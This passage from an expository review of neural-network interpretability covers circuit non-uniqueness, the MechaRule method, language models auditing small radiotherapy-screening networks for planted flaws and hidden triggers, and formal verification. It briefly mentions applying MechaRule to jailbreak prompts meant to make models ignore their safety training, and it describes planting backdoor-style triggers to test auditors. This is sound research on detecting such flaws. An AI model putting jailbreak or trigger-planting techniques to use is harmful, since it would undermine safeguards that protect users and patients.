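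*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm aligns perfectly with any network if the mapping from activations to the algorithm's steps can be arbitrarily complex. In its experiments, alignment was nearly perfect even in untrained networks with random weights, probably because activations that still distinguish the inputs contain enough information for a flexible mapping to compute the steps itself. The paper suggests allowing only linear mappings if there is reason to think that the network stores the relevant features linearly. This narrows the candidates but relies on an assumption about networks, much as the analyst of the right-to-counsel cases had to assume that an extra favourable fact never hurts a defendant.

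Méloux and colleagues discuss the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts what the model will do or lets people control it. This is a good reply if the rival explanations differ only in their internal steps. An applicant whose form is sent back needs to know that a signature is missing, and that reason is the same in both versions of the program. The reply is less convincing if a developer wants to change the model, because a change that is safe for the counting version may break the who-signed version.

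Another reply is to require an explanation to meet several criteria at different levels of description instead of passing a single test, or to account for all of the network's states and justify leaving any part out. Méloux and colleagues favour exploring both ideas but did not test whether either would reduce their lists to one explanation. They also allow that a unique explanation may be unattainable, as in classical mechanics, where two formulations posit different underlying quantities and make identical predictions.

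### Circuits in language models

Researchers cannot list every circuit in a language model, but they can search for alternatives to a known one. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* with GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name, in this case "Mary". After finding one circuit, the researchers searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits contained 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections and shared only 96, yet each chose the right name every time.

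The researchers call this overlap close to chance, but two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 connections. The shared connections may also matter out of proportion to their number. When the researchers removed the first circuit, the rest of the model was right only 46% of the time, although it still contained all but 96 of the second circuit's connections. Either the missing 96 were essential or other connections interfered.

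The circuits found in 20 searches shared only 11 connections, but random circuits would almost certainly have shared none. Those 11 alone gave the right name over 90% of the time, and three of them alone gave it 86.7% of the time. In the full model, removing any one of the three made almost no difference, but removing any two reduced accuracy to below 32%. An auditor who tested one connection at a time would have missed all three, just as single flips miss conditions when an applicant qualifies by two routes.

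Without the three connections, the search found no circuit that was more than 80% accurate on the whole task. It did find good circuits when the researchers split the sentences into two types by the order of the names. What looks like one task may therefore involve more than one mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) applies this idea by grouping examples with similar computation and looking for a separate circuit for each group. It treats the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms that still need to be tested.

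Circuits that share few connections may still perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a piece of text from earlier in the prompt, varying only how common the copied pieces were in the training data. The circuits came from five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Those for rare and common pieces looked different, but connections specific to one frequency group also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core that most groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

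Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small networks to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. They first removed components to confirm that the two rules relied on different parts of the network, and their tests then detected the difference. An auditor could similarly extract a circuit several times, keep the connections that recur in most runs, and try the resulting circuit on other kinds of input. Agreement across inputs would be evidence of a shared computation, though the comparison could miss very small differences.

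Auditors can reach different explanations of the same behaviour if they make different choices about how to extract the circuits. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) applied 15,840 combinations of published settings to GPT-2 small on the same name-completion task, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Two combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) attributed the behaviour mainly to the early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) attributed it to the late layers.

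Part of this disagreement arose because the circuits differed in size. With size held fixed and left out of the statement, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the layers, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The extracted circuits therefore contain some information, but two careful auditors could easily contradict each other. The circuits also behaved alike hardly more often than chance, so the disagreement isn't just between different descriptions of one computation. Mahale's result concerns a single small model, and Makou and colleagues used a different task, so the two results don't contradict each other.

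### Searching for activations that matter to a rule

Black-box rule extraction and the study of circuits usually proceed separately. *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) combines them in a method called MechaRule. The researchers applied it to Qwen2-7B, Qwen2-1.5B and GPT-J-6B, all released in 2024 or earlier. The main tasks were arithmetic with numbers below 300 and prompts meant to make the models ignore their safety training.

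In the arithmetic task, MechaRule first uses RuleSHAP to find rules that separate the questions a model gets right from those it gets wrong, such as whether the first number is divisible by 3 or the result lies between 175 and 200. Each rule divides the questions into those that match it and those that don't. A quick approximate method then shortlists about 43,000 activations that might matter. For each one, the researchers want to know whether replacing it with its average value changes at least 20% of the outcomes in either group.

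Testing 43,000 activations one by one would be slow, so MechaRule tests them in groups. If replacing a whole group causes a clear change in too few outcomes, the search drops the group. Otherwise it splits the group in half and tests each half. Suppose only one of 1,024 activations matters. The search tests the full group and then two halves at each of ten levels, so it needs 21 tests instead of 1,024. But it can miss an important activation if replacing others at the same time hides its effect, because it then drops the whole group.

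Finally, RuleSHAP looks for an "anchored rule" that predicts on which questions replacing a given activation will change the outcome. Across both tasks and all three models, the search found 1,749 activations, and 399 of them had an anchored rule with a Matthews correlation of at least 0.70 on new questions.

The researchers repeated the search with other ways of dividing and choosing the questions.

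| How the search divided and chose the questions | Activations with a good anchored rule |
|---|---|
| Learned rules, varied questions | 399 |
| Groups of questions with similar activations, no rule | 342 |
| Learned rules, randomly chosen questions | 258 |
| Fake rules, learned from shuffled results | 124 |

Compared with using no rules, using accurate rules found 57 more activations and using fake ones found 218 fewer, so false rules hurt much more than accurate rules helped. Replacing varied questions with random ones reduced the number found by 141, a larger effect than the gain from accurate rules. These results are some evidence that the learned rules match divisions inside the model, but grouping without rules did nearly as well.

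Sovrano and colleagues also checked part of the search by testing every shortlisted activation separately. MechaRule had found 129 of the 133 activations with the largest effects (97.0%), using only 2.14% as many tests. Across all effect sizes, it had found 791 of 1,198 (66.0%). It found 79% of the activations whose replacement turned a success into a failure, but only 11% of those whose replacement turned a failure into a success, which are the ones an auditor would need to find the cause of a model's errors.

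### Does MechaRule escape non-uniqueness?

Interventions provide evidence that outputs alone can't. If replacing an activation changes a fifth of the answers, an explanation that gives that activation no role is probably wrong. But many different explanations can give it a role. In the exclusive-or network, replacing the unit that tracks the number of true inputs would probably change some outputs, whether we read that unit as "neither" or as "not both". Sovrano and colleagues claim only "necessity under ablation, not sufficiency, uniqueness, or minimality", where ablation means removing or replacing a part.

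Even when removing neurons damages a model's answers, those neurons may not carry information specific to each answer. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, set 12 chosen neurons in a small language model to zero while it answered questions about capital cities. This reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz gave the 12 neurons the values they had on other questions, almost nothing changed. They were supplying a nearly constant signal and showed no sign of carrying information about any particular city. MechaRule avoids this particular mistake because it uses average values instead of zeros, and average values also had almost no effect in Yavuz's experiment.

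An anchored rule is also easy to misread, because it predicts when replacing an activation changes the outcome, and this may differ from what the activation represents. If an activation slightly raises the right answer's score on every question, replacing it will change the answer only where the top scores were already close. The anchored rule would then describe which questions are hard for the model.

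Yavuz found signs of the same dependence on close calls in a second experiment, which used questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?" Copying 12 activations from a simpler question, about who the main character is, often changed the answer from Scar to Simba. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full set worked, two subsets with no neuron in common each met the criterion for changing the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only weakly favored the right answer, and in 4 of the 13 where it favored that answer more strongly. The study was a small pilot, and Yavuz chose the line between weak and strong preferences after seeing some of the results.

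MechaRule's results also depend on the researchers' choices. For Qwen2-7B's arithmetic, they normally replaced an activation with its average for that position in the answer. When they used a real value close to its overall average, the number of activations with an anchored rule fell from 135 to 50. The approximate method that makes the shortlist placed 37 of its top 50 activations in one late layer and none in layers 3 and 4. But 42 of the 50 activations with the largest measured effects were in those two early layers. Mahale's circuits showed much the same split between early and late layers.

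MechaRule finds parts of a network that matter under a particular intervention and describes when they matter, but it doesn't identify which mechanism they belong to. Researchers could test it more strictly on networks like those Makou and colleagues trained, which have one rule for each cue and separately confirmed parts for each rule. They could count how many of the activations MechaRule finds belong to the right rule.

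## Reading clinical decision rules from network weights

If a network has only a few hundred weights, an auditor can start from the complete list, which determines every decision the network will make. The hard part is turning the numbers into a rule. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, a November 2026 preprint, Nusrat and Nusrat gave this task to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. They trained small networks to screen requests for radiotherapy plans, planted flaws in most of the networks, and tested whether Opus could find and repair the flaws using only the weights and a written protocol.

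### Four rules for a radiotherapy request

Radiotherapy has to deliver enough radiation to a tumour while sparing the organs around it. For a head or neck tumour, a planning request sets dose goals in gray (Gy), and some combinations of goals are impossible. The network's job is to escalate impossible requests to a physicist and a physician and to send the others straight to automated planning. The protocol requires escalation if at least one of four rules applies:

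- **Cap rule:** the coverage goal, which is the dose that 95% of the target must receive, is above the cap on the target's hottest spot.
- **Mandible rule:** too much of the mandible (the lower jawbone) lies inside the target, and the coverage goal is above the mandible's dose limit.
- **Cord rule:** the dose limit for the spinal cord is below the lowest dose achievable for this patient's anatomy.
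- **Missing-structure rule:** a goal names a structure that is absent from the patient's data.

The mandible rule is the only one that requires two conditions to hold together. Up to 5% of the target may receive less than the coverage dose, which is 7.5 cc of a 150 cc target. If 15.3 cc of mandible lies inside that target, at least 7.8 cc of it must receive the full 66.5 Gy, but the protocol allows only 0.1 cc to exceed the mandible limit of 53.1 Gy. No plan can satisfy both requirements. A smaller overlap or a higher mandible limit would solve the problem. The whole protocol is a disjunction of conjunctions, like the rules that Hauser and colleagues fitted to shoppers.

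### How a rule disappears in training

In the training data for the first four networks, the mandible rule applied to a request only when the cap rule did too. The table shows the possible combinations when the other two rules don't apply.

| Cap rule applies | Mandible rule applies | Correct decision | Present in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Plan | Yes |
| Yes | No | Escalate | Yes |
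| Yes | Yes | Escalate | Yes |
| No | Yes | Escalate | No |

A network that ignores the mandible gets the first three rows right. In the training data, the mandible rule applied only when the cap rule did, so "cap rule or mandible rule" always gives the same answer as "cap rule", and using the mandible doesn't improve the network's accuracy. As with the confounded features in the loan audit, more data from the same source wouldn't help, even if it were used for testing. The cap rule doesn't have to depend on the mandible rule for this to happen. It often applied by itself, and the networks learned it.

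All four networks misclassified every request in the last row and no others in the test set. They would send the request with the 66.5 Gy goal to automated planning if its cap were 70 Gy.

### The networks and the audit

Each of the main networks had eight inputs, two hidden layers of 16 units and one output score, with a positive score meaning "escalate". A unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, adds a constant called a bias, and passes on the result only if it is positive. Each main network had 433 parameters, counting both weights and biases. Four wider networks had either 1,377 or 4,801 parameters each.

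The main set contained 21 networks, three for each of seven conditions. In four conditions, a confound hid one rule behind another. In the fifth, the training labels followed an outdated version of the cord rule that escalated only when the limit was more than 3 Gy too low. In the sixth, a trigger sent requests with a missing structure to automated planning if the target's volume was between 212 and 216 cc. The last three networks were healthy, and the researchers trained two more healthy networks in a pilot. All the requests were synthetic, so the study can't measure how often hospitals encounter flaws like these.

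Opus received the protocol, the input ranges and the network's weights, but no data and no tools for running code. It had to decide whether the network followed the protocol on every request within those ranges, describe any deviations as conditions on the inputs, and correct them with as few changes to the weights as possible. Disagreements within 0.3 Gy or 0.3 cc of a threshold didn't count.

Nusrat and Nusrat tested every claim on about 420,000 requests. They confirmed a claim if at least 80% of the requests matching its description failed in the way Opus had said, though a rate of 30% was enough if it was at least 20 times the rate elsewhere. The confirmed claims counted as a detection only if they covered at least half of the failures that the planted flaw caused. This standard is much stricter than the one for the introspection adapter, which required only the right general category.

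### The point at which a unit switches on

The shifted cord threshold can be found with a short calculation on one unit. The networks received each dose as (dose − 50)/10. Suppose that a first-layer unit has a weight of *w* on the lowest achievable cord dose, a weight of −*w* on the cord limit, and a bias of *b*. The 50s cancel, and the unit's total is

*w* × deficit/10 + *b*,

where the deficit is how far the limit falls below the achievable dose. The unit becomes active when this total passes zero, at a deficit of −10*b*/*w*.

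With invented values of *w* = 2 and *b* = 0, the unit switches on as soon as the limit is too low. With a bias of −0.52, it switches on only once the deficit exceeds 2.6 Gy. A deficit of 2 Gy then gives a total of 0.4 − 0.52 = −0.12, so the unit outputs nothing, just as it would if the cord limit were acceptable.

In the three networks with the shifted threshold, the first cord unit to switch on did so at a deficit of 2.5 to 2.7 Gy. In every other network with a cord unit, the first one switched on at 0.03 Gy or less. The 2.5 to 2.7 Gy values are slightly below the planted 3 Gy, presumably because the unit's output has to grow before it can change the decision.

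Opus reported a shift of about 3 Gy in all three networks, and its answers contained calculations of this kind. Nusrat and Nusrat could record only its final answers, and they didn't confirm the role of the units it named by switching them off. Opus's repairs changed the biases of one to three of these units and removed the fault, which is some evidence that it had found the right ones.

### Diagnosis or guesswork

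Opus identified the flaw in 16 of the 18 flawed networks, or 89% (95% confidence interval 67% to 97%). It found all 15 hidden rules and shifted thresholds but only one of the three triggers. The interval accounts for the number of networks but not the variety of flaws. The three networks in each condition differed only in their random seed, so the study is weak evidence of how well Opus would identify a new kind of flaw.

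Opus could have guessed some of the answers from the protocol, because the mandible rule is more complicated than the others and so an obvious place to expect an error. To check this, the researchers gave it the same instructions three times without the weights. Each time, it ranked the mandible rule as the most likely to fail, but it predicted the opposite error, that the network would escalate acceptable overlaps. One attempt explicitly gave "follows" as the default verdict.

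Given the weights, Opus named the right rule in all 12 networks with a confound and gave the right direction for the mandible rule. It must have used the weights, because naming the mandible rule every time would have been right for only three of the 12, and picking one of the four rules at random for each network would get all 12 right about once in 17 million attempts.

The guess about the mandible did reappear when the audits went badly. Of 49 claims from all the models and methods tested, the researchers judged 37 correct, eight partly right and four false. All four false claims were that the network used the mandible rule, when nobody had hidden that rule in it. Three came from audits of weights, and the models had described those answers as unfinished. An auditor can use the no-weights control to decide when to be more suspicious of a diagnosis, by checking whether the model also gives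 it without access to the network.

The trigger networks had learned something different from the rule in their training labels. Inside the volume window, the first network missed 99.2% of requests with a missing structure when no mandible lay inside the target, but only 1.6% when some did. In effect, it had added the condition that some mandible must lie inside the target. Researchers can therefore safely use a planted rule as an answer key only after checking what the network actually does, as Nusrat and Nusrat did before the audits.

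Opus correctly reported the hidden mandible rule in all of the first four networks, but it overlooked another flaw that nobody had planted. When a missing structure was the only problem with a request, these networks sent the request to automated planning about a quarter of the time.

### Simpler ways to find the same flaws

When a network ignores a rule, the inputs that only that rule uses tend to have weak weights. The researchers measured the overall size of the first-layer weights on each input and picked the rule whose inputs had the weakest weights. This was the hidden rule in all 20 networks with a confound, including the pilot and wider networks. They found all three shifted thresholds from switch-on points but none from weight size, and found no triggers with either method.

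The researchers chose both statistics knowing which flaws they had planted, while Opus had to decide for itself what to look for. An auditor using the first statistic would also need a cut-off to decide whether anything was wrong, because some rule always has the weakest weights, even in a healthy network. Still, the success of such simple checks limits what we can conclude from the 15 detections. Each of these flaws was visible in single units, and the study doesn't test whether Opus could find a fault spread across several.

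Black-box testing was also faster. Without the weights, Opus could submit up to three batches of 50 requests and see the score and decision for each. It used 117 to 150 requests and took two to three minutes per network. Reading the weights of the main networks with a hidden mandible rule took 15 to 26 minutes. Opus tried black-box testing on five networks with a confound or a shifted threshold, one from each condition, and found the flaw in all five.

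This is less surprising than it sounds, because the protocol shows which requests to try. A request to which only one rule applies tests that rule by itself. For three of the four hidden rules, a single such request would almost certainly expose the confound. The networks with a hidden missing-structure rule failed on only 54% to 68% of these requests, but five random ones would still expose the confound about 98% of the time.

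The protocol was precise enough to turn into code, so the researchers could also compare every decision with the correct one. They ran all 21 networks on nearly 400,000 requests in 0.4 seconds. Networks with a hidden rule or shifted threshold made at least 10,523 errors, those with a trigger made 354 to 473, and the healthy ones made at most three.

| Method | Hidden rules and shifted thresholds found | Triggers found | Healthy networks cleared |
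|---|---|---|---|
| Opus reading the weights | 15 of 15 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 5 without forcing |
| Two weight statistics | 15 of 15 | 0 of 3 | Not tested |
| Opus with black-box queries | 5 of 5 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Testing against the protocol | 15 of 15 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Opus found the trigger in one network by reading weights, while the black-box audit found it in another. The audit described a volume window 4.5 times as wide as the real one, and this description passed only because the researchers had sampled the real window heavily.

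For these networks, testing against the protocol is clearly the best way to detect flaws. It requires exact rules, which an auditor of a safety filter, for example, doesn't have. But Opus had exact rules too, so the study can't show that reading weights would work with a vaguer description of what a model should do.

### Small repairs and large weights

Opus repaired all 16 networks whose flaws it had identified, leaving no errors in the regions the flaws had affected. In 14 of the networks, the repair introduced no new errors. In the other two, which both had a shifted cord threshold, the edits caused 2 and 18 unnecessary escalations among about 420,000 requests.

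The median repair changed three of the 433 parameters, but restoring the mandible rule meant changing between 21 and 53. A single unit can't require two conditions because it adds up its inputs, so a very large overlap could make up for a high mandible limit. In the four pilot networks, Opus used two first-layer units, one for each condition, and a second-layer unit that became active only when both held.

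A constructed example shows one way to do this. The inputs *u*₁ and *u*₂ are positive when the first and second conditions *fail*, respectively, and zero otherwise. The second-layer unit has a bias of 1 and a weight of −*K* on each input. It outputs 1 if both conditions hold and 0 if either fails by more than 1/*K*, regardless of the other. A sharp boundary therefore requires a large *K*.

Some of Opus's repairs used weights as high as 20 million, which failed when the network ran with 16-bit numbers. Developers often use 16-bit numbers to save time, but the usual format can't represent anything above about 65,500. All eight edits with weights of 100,000 or more failed in this format, including one by another model. In seven of them, the score became undefined for every request. An undefined score isn't above zero, so the network sent every request to automated planning. A hospital that tested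 the repair at higher precision and then switched to 16 bits would have disabled its safety check without noticing.

Fine-tuning on 200,000 correctly labelled requests is a conventional alternative. With the networks' original training schedule, it took about three seconds and repaired all 18 networks in every run, including those with triggers. It usually made only a few correct decisions wrong (median 3, maximum 114), but it changed at least 432 of the 433 parameters. The main advantage of Opus's repairs is that a physicist can check three changed parameters by hand. Random edits of the same number and size as Opus's left an average error of 51% in the affected regions, so the choice of parameters mattered.

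### Clearing a healthy network

Opus did much worse on the five healthy networks. It cleared two on its own. When an audit reached its limit on time or output, the researchers asked for a final answer. Opus then gave a third network a "follows" verdict, which it called "a tentative reading of the weights, not a checked result". On a fourth, its forced verdict wrongly reported a broken mandible rule, and the accompanying edit made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. Opus never reached a verdict on the fifth.

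A single wrong answer proves that a network is faulty, but showing that it is correct means accounting for every possible request. When Opus found a unit that switched on too late, it could choose a request in the affected range and work out the network's answer by hand. A unit that switches on at the right point doesn't prove the network correct, because other units may cancel its effect for some inputs. The 32 units in the smaller networks have up to 4.3 billion on/off combinations, although many can't occur.

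Nusrat and Nusrat asked whether the network followed the protocol on *every* request. In their own tests, four of the five healthy networks made between one and seven errors, so the strictly correct answer for those four was "no". The study counted "follows" as correct, which is reasonable in practice because a few errors in 400,000 is a tiny rate, but it means a perfect auditor would have failed this part of the study.

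Some of the difficulty may have come from the setup. A safety classifier interrupted five of the eight audits of healthy networks, compared with one of 23 audits of networks with confounds or shifted thresholds. One of the successful clearances used about 275,000 tokens (pieces of text), which was more than the first round of audits allowed. With only five networks, the 95% interval for the clearance rate runs from 12% to 77%.

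A clean verdict was not very reliable either. Of the four networks that Opus said followed the protocol, with or without forcing, one contained a trigger. The researchers also tried four other Anthropic models. Sonnet 5.5 cleared a healthy network only when forced, Haiku 5.5 raised a false alarm, and Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.1 reached no verdict. The last two had half the output limit per reply, so the comparison doesn't show which model is the best auditor.

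Being able to calculate may help. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra run calculations on networks that predicted deaths after a brain haemorrhage. Astra raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks without a planted relationship, and one false alarm in six runs on a network without a planted bias. Access to the weights made no measurable difference to its accuracy. However, Liu and Yang counted only claimed effects above a minimum size as false alarms, so Astra, unlike Opus, did not have to rule out every small error.

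### What formal verification would add

Testing can also miss a small faulty region of inputs. If a network makes no errors on 400,000 random requests, its error rate on requests from the same source is probably below 7.5 in a million (at 95% confidence), but it may not be zero. Formal verification covers all the inputs in a given range. Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves that a network has a specified property or returns a counterexample.

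For the mandible rule, the auditor would use the verifier to search for a request where at least 0.4 cc of the mandible must receive the full dose, the coverage goal is at least 0.3 Gy above the mandible limit, and the score is zero or less. These figures include the tolerance Nusrat and Nusrat allowed. If the verifier proves that no such request exists, the network never misses a mandible problem outside that tolerance. The other three rules each need a similar search. Two more searches would cover unnecessary escalations, one for requests with an acceptable overlap and one for requests with a high enough mandible limit. Checking the whole protocol would take six searches.

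*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes how verifiers divide a problem by fixing one unit at a time as on or off. Once every unit is fixed, the network is a weighted sum, which is easy to check. The verifier doesn't have to go through all 4.3 billion combinations, because it can calculate limits on each unit's total and discard cases that can't occur. In the earlier example with a bias of −0.52, the cord unit is off for every deficit between 0.3 and 2.5 Gy, so a search within that range can skip every combination in which it is on.

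*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) notes that the exact problem is NP-complete. Verifiers therefore start with a looser approximation of the units that could be on or off. They stop if this proves the property, and split the problem further if it doesn't.

The networks in the radiotherapy study, which have eight inputs and 32 to 128 hidden units, are probably small enough to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard test on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units and five inputs, with a time limit of 116 seconds per property. Another test covers safety properties that must hold across a range of states, for networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. Nusrat and Nusrat didn't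 try verification, although they thought it would probably do better than Opus on networks of this size.

A verifier would have rejected at least four of the five healthy networks, since they made errors outside the tolerance. The hospital would then have to correct those errors or decide that it could accept them, for example by relaxing the property. Verification would also be a good test of the repairs. The researchers searched about 20 million further requests per repair and found no new errors from 12 of the 16 repairs, but such a search can't rule them out.

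A proof applies only to the protocol as someone has written it in code. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while real software rounds its numbers, so one of the repairs that failed in 16-bit arithmetic could still pass verification. Verifiers can also contain bugs. In the competition's main track, the winning program solved 3,164 problems but gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The lowest-ranked program gave 955 such answers.

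A counterexample also doesn't explain the fault, but an auditor could start from it and make changes one at a time, as in the loan audit. Random queries seldom produce a counterexample when the trigger is rare.

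## What weights do not show about meaning, context and rare triggers

A network's weights fully specify what it does on any input when "paired with an architecture", the plan of which numbers multiply which, as Atkinson (2024) writes in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*. Nusrat and Nusrat write, less carefully, that the weights "hold a complete description" of the network's behaviour. But the weights fix only which output numbers follow from which input numbers, while an auditor wants a statement such as "the model rejects applicants without a deposit".

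The weights also contain a lot of detail that makes no difference to the rule. As Han, Wang and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026), swapping two units in a hidden layer along with their connections changes the list of weights but not the function. The hidden units in each of the smaller radiotherapy networks can be ordered in about 4 × 10²⁶ ways without changing the network's decisions. In the exclusive-or networks, by contrast, a single set of weights supported many explanations.

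### One set of weights, two rules

Suppose a unit adds three inputs, each 0 or 1, subtracts 2, and is active only if the result is positive. It is then active only when all three inputs are 1. If a programmer uses 1 to mean sufficient income in the first input, no missed payments in the second and a large enough deposit in the third, and treats an active unit as an acceptance, the unit applies the lender's rule that applicants must meet all three conditions.

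Another programmer enters 1 when the applicant *lacks* a feature and treats an active unit as a rejection. The weights are the same, but the rule has become disjunctive, because the lender now rejects only applicants who lack all three features and accepts anyone who has at least one.

A network's weights don't show what its inputs and outputs mean or what units they are in. That information is in the code that prepares the data, in the documentation, or in somebody's memory. For example, if a cord unit in a radiotherapy network switches on at 0.26, a reader needs to know that the network receives doses in tens of gray to work out that this means 2.6 Gy. Nusrat and Nusrat gave Opus this scaling, along with the meaning of every input and of the output.

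An auditor without such labels has to guess them. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested how well Claude Opus 5.5 could do this for image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. Opus received every weight as plain text and the formulas for each layer, but no class names or tools.

Opus correctly inferred that two of the networks had learned from grey images, although the prompt described all inputs as colour pictures. If the red, green and blue values of every pixel are equal, training changes their weights by equal amounts, so the gaps between those weights stay as they were at the random start, when none could exceed 0.385. No gap in these two networks exceeded that limit. This evidence was weaker than it looked, though, because the gaps also stayed below 0.385 in two networks trained on colour photographs of fast food. The grey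 images were Japanese characters, but Opus mistook them for handwritten digits.

### The renumbered classes

Ahmed's most informative test used CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of small photographs in ten classes. In the standard order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the other six are animals. Opus named CIFAR-10 for each of the first two networks it saw, with 90% and 92% confidence. It had real evidence, because several hidden units push the vehicle outputs one way and the animal outputs the other.

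Ahmed then renumbered the outputs of one network so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7. Its accuracy stayed at 82%. Opus found the grouping at the new positions, but still concluded that the outputs followed the standard order and misnamed all nine pairs of classes it interpreted. For example, it mistook "automobile" and "truck" for "deer" and "horse". The names must have come from its memory of CIFAR-10, not from the weights. In another session, on a network with the usual order, Opus had noted that the weights show which outputs pair up, but not which member of a pair is which.

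Opus made a stranger mistake with a network that sorted satellite images into six types of land cover with 99.57% accuracy. It described the training data as photographs of animals, with 70% confidence. It had correctly noticed a feature that responds to dark green and favours output 4, but it labelled that output "frog" when it stood for trees.

Ahmed ran most of these tests, including the one with renumbered outputs, only once and on a single model. They show that a correct name can come from memory, but not how often this happens.

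What the weights leave out is only part of the reason for these mistakes. Opus knew that the inputs were pixels, and the weights determine which pictures raise output 4. Somebody who ran the network on a few hundred satellite images would soon see that those pictures show trees. A better reader might have worked this out without running anything, but would still need to know what trees look like from above, which the network doesn't supply. With three unlabelled yes-or-no inputs, as in the lender's unit, a reader would have nothing to recognise.

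### Naming a game from its weights

Ahmed was responding to *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026), which reported much more impressive results with GPT-6 Astra. Without tools, Astra read the 17,253 weights of a small network and answered with 99% confidence that the network played Breakout, an arcade game in which a paddle bounces a ball at bricks. It also wrote working game-playing networks from scratch. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, points out that the eight experiments vary in strength and that some rest on three or four correct answers to toy problems.

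The game result held up when Goworek, Hickey and colleagues repeated it at the Alan Turing Institute (*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, 2026). Astra and Opus each named the right game in 12 of 12 attempts but did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the weights, so the answers depended on the weights.

They also depended on labels. Each input corresponded to one square of the board and one kind of object, such as "agent" or "obstacle", and the prompt listed these kinds. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, used three lines of Python to measure how strongly the first layer responds to each square, and plotted the results as a heatmap. In Breakout, the squares that matter for the agent form a horizontal line at the bottom, where the paddle moves, so most people who know the game would recognise it.

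To test whether Astra could identify more than a game's layout, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that Takehi and colleagues had not used. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which moles pop up from nine holes. Astra found the holes and named the game in all three attempts, but reported that the player collects a mole by stepping on it. The player actually has to stand on the mole's square and choose the action labelled "no-op", which normally does nothing. In another game, the player steers a falling asteroid while a spaceship fires at it. Astra described the moving hazards but never identified the ship as their source.

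Goworek and colleagues count these as failures to see how the game works, and say an audit would need to catch such things. But a game-playing network only turns a picture of the board into a choice of move. It may favour "no-op" when the player is standing on a mole. A good reader could find that preference in the weights, but not the fact that "no-op" hits the mole, which is in the game's program. A loan model poses the same problem if its output is "2" and other software decides whether 2 means "reject" or "send to a human".

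### Rules in prompts, documents and code

The software around a network can determine what type of rule the whole system follows. Suppose a network counts how many of the lender's three conditions an applicant meets, and a separate line of code accepts the applicant if the count reaches a cut-off. The rule is conjunctive if the cut-off is 3 and disjunctive if it is 1, as in Kohli and Jedidi's family of rules. Changing that one digit in the code changes the type of rule without changing the weights.

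A bank that uses a language model can keep rules in many more places. The operator might instruct the model to decline anyone without a deposit. A search program might fetch the current lending policy and add it to the prompt. The model might use a tool that returns a score from a credit agency, and other code might override the model's answer for large loans. If an employee edits the lending policy, the bank will make different decisions with the same model.

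All of this is consistent with Atkinson's version of the claim. Instructions and retrieved documents are part of the input, and the weights determine how the model responds to any input, but not which input the bank sends. At best, an auditor who could interpret the weights perfectly could say how the model would treat an applicant under every possible set of instructions, but would still need the actual instructions to know how it treats applicants now.

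The thresholds in Sovrano's planted rules were also outside the model, so nobody could have found them by reading GPT-4o's weights.

Weights cannot show a rule that the operator keeps outside them, but this limit is easy to get around if the operator cooperates. The auditor can ask for the complete prompts as the model received them, the code that handles its answers, and settings such as the temperature. If the operator refuses, the auditor can still run black-box tests on the whole system. These detect the effects of a rule wherever the operator keeps it, but they don't reveal where that is.

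### Following a calculation through several layers

Other gaps arise because the arithmetic is difficult. The flaws that Opus found in the radiotherapy networks were visible in single units, but if a rule depends on several layers, the reader has to carry the results of one layer into the next.

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) studied this step in isolation. They fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters to predict a tiny transformer's output from its weights and an input. Each transformer (the type of network used in language models) had one layer and about 2,000 parameters, and sorted short sequences into ten classes. Every training step used a different transformer, so the language model could not memorise the answers.

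The reader first learned to multiply a list of inputs by a set of weights and add up the results. Its accuracy stayed around 10%, or chance level, for about 2,000 training steps, then jumped to about 92%. But when Kabra and colleagues asked it to carry out a block of several such operations at once, its accuracy stalled at 45%. They traced this to a shortcut. The block adds its input back in at the end, and a guess based on that input alone, ignoring the weights, is right 45.1% of the time.

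The researchers solved the problem by having the reader perform one set of weighted sums at a time, five for each prediction, while ordinary code did everything in between. Accuracy on new transformers rose to 99%. The reader could use any one set of weights, but it needed outside code to chain the steps together. The experiment tests what a language model can learn. It is not a practical way to run a network, since ordinary code could also have done the weighted sums, and it did not require the reader to state a rule.

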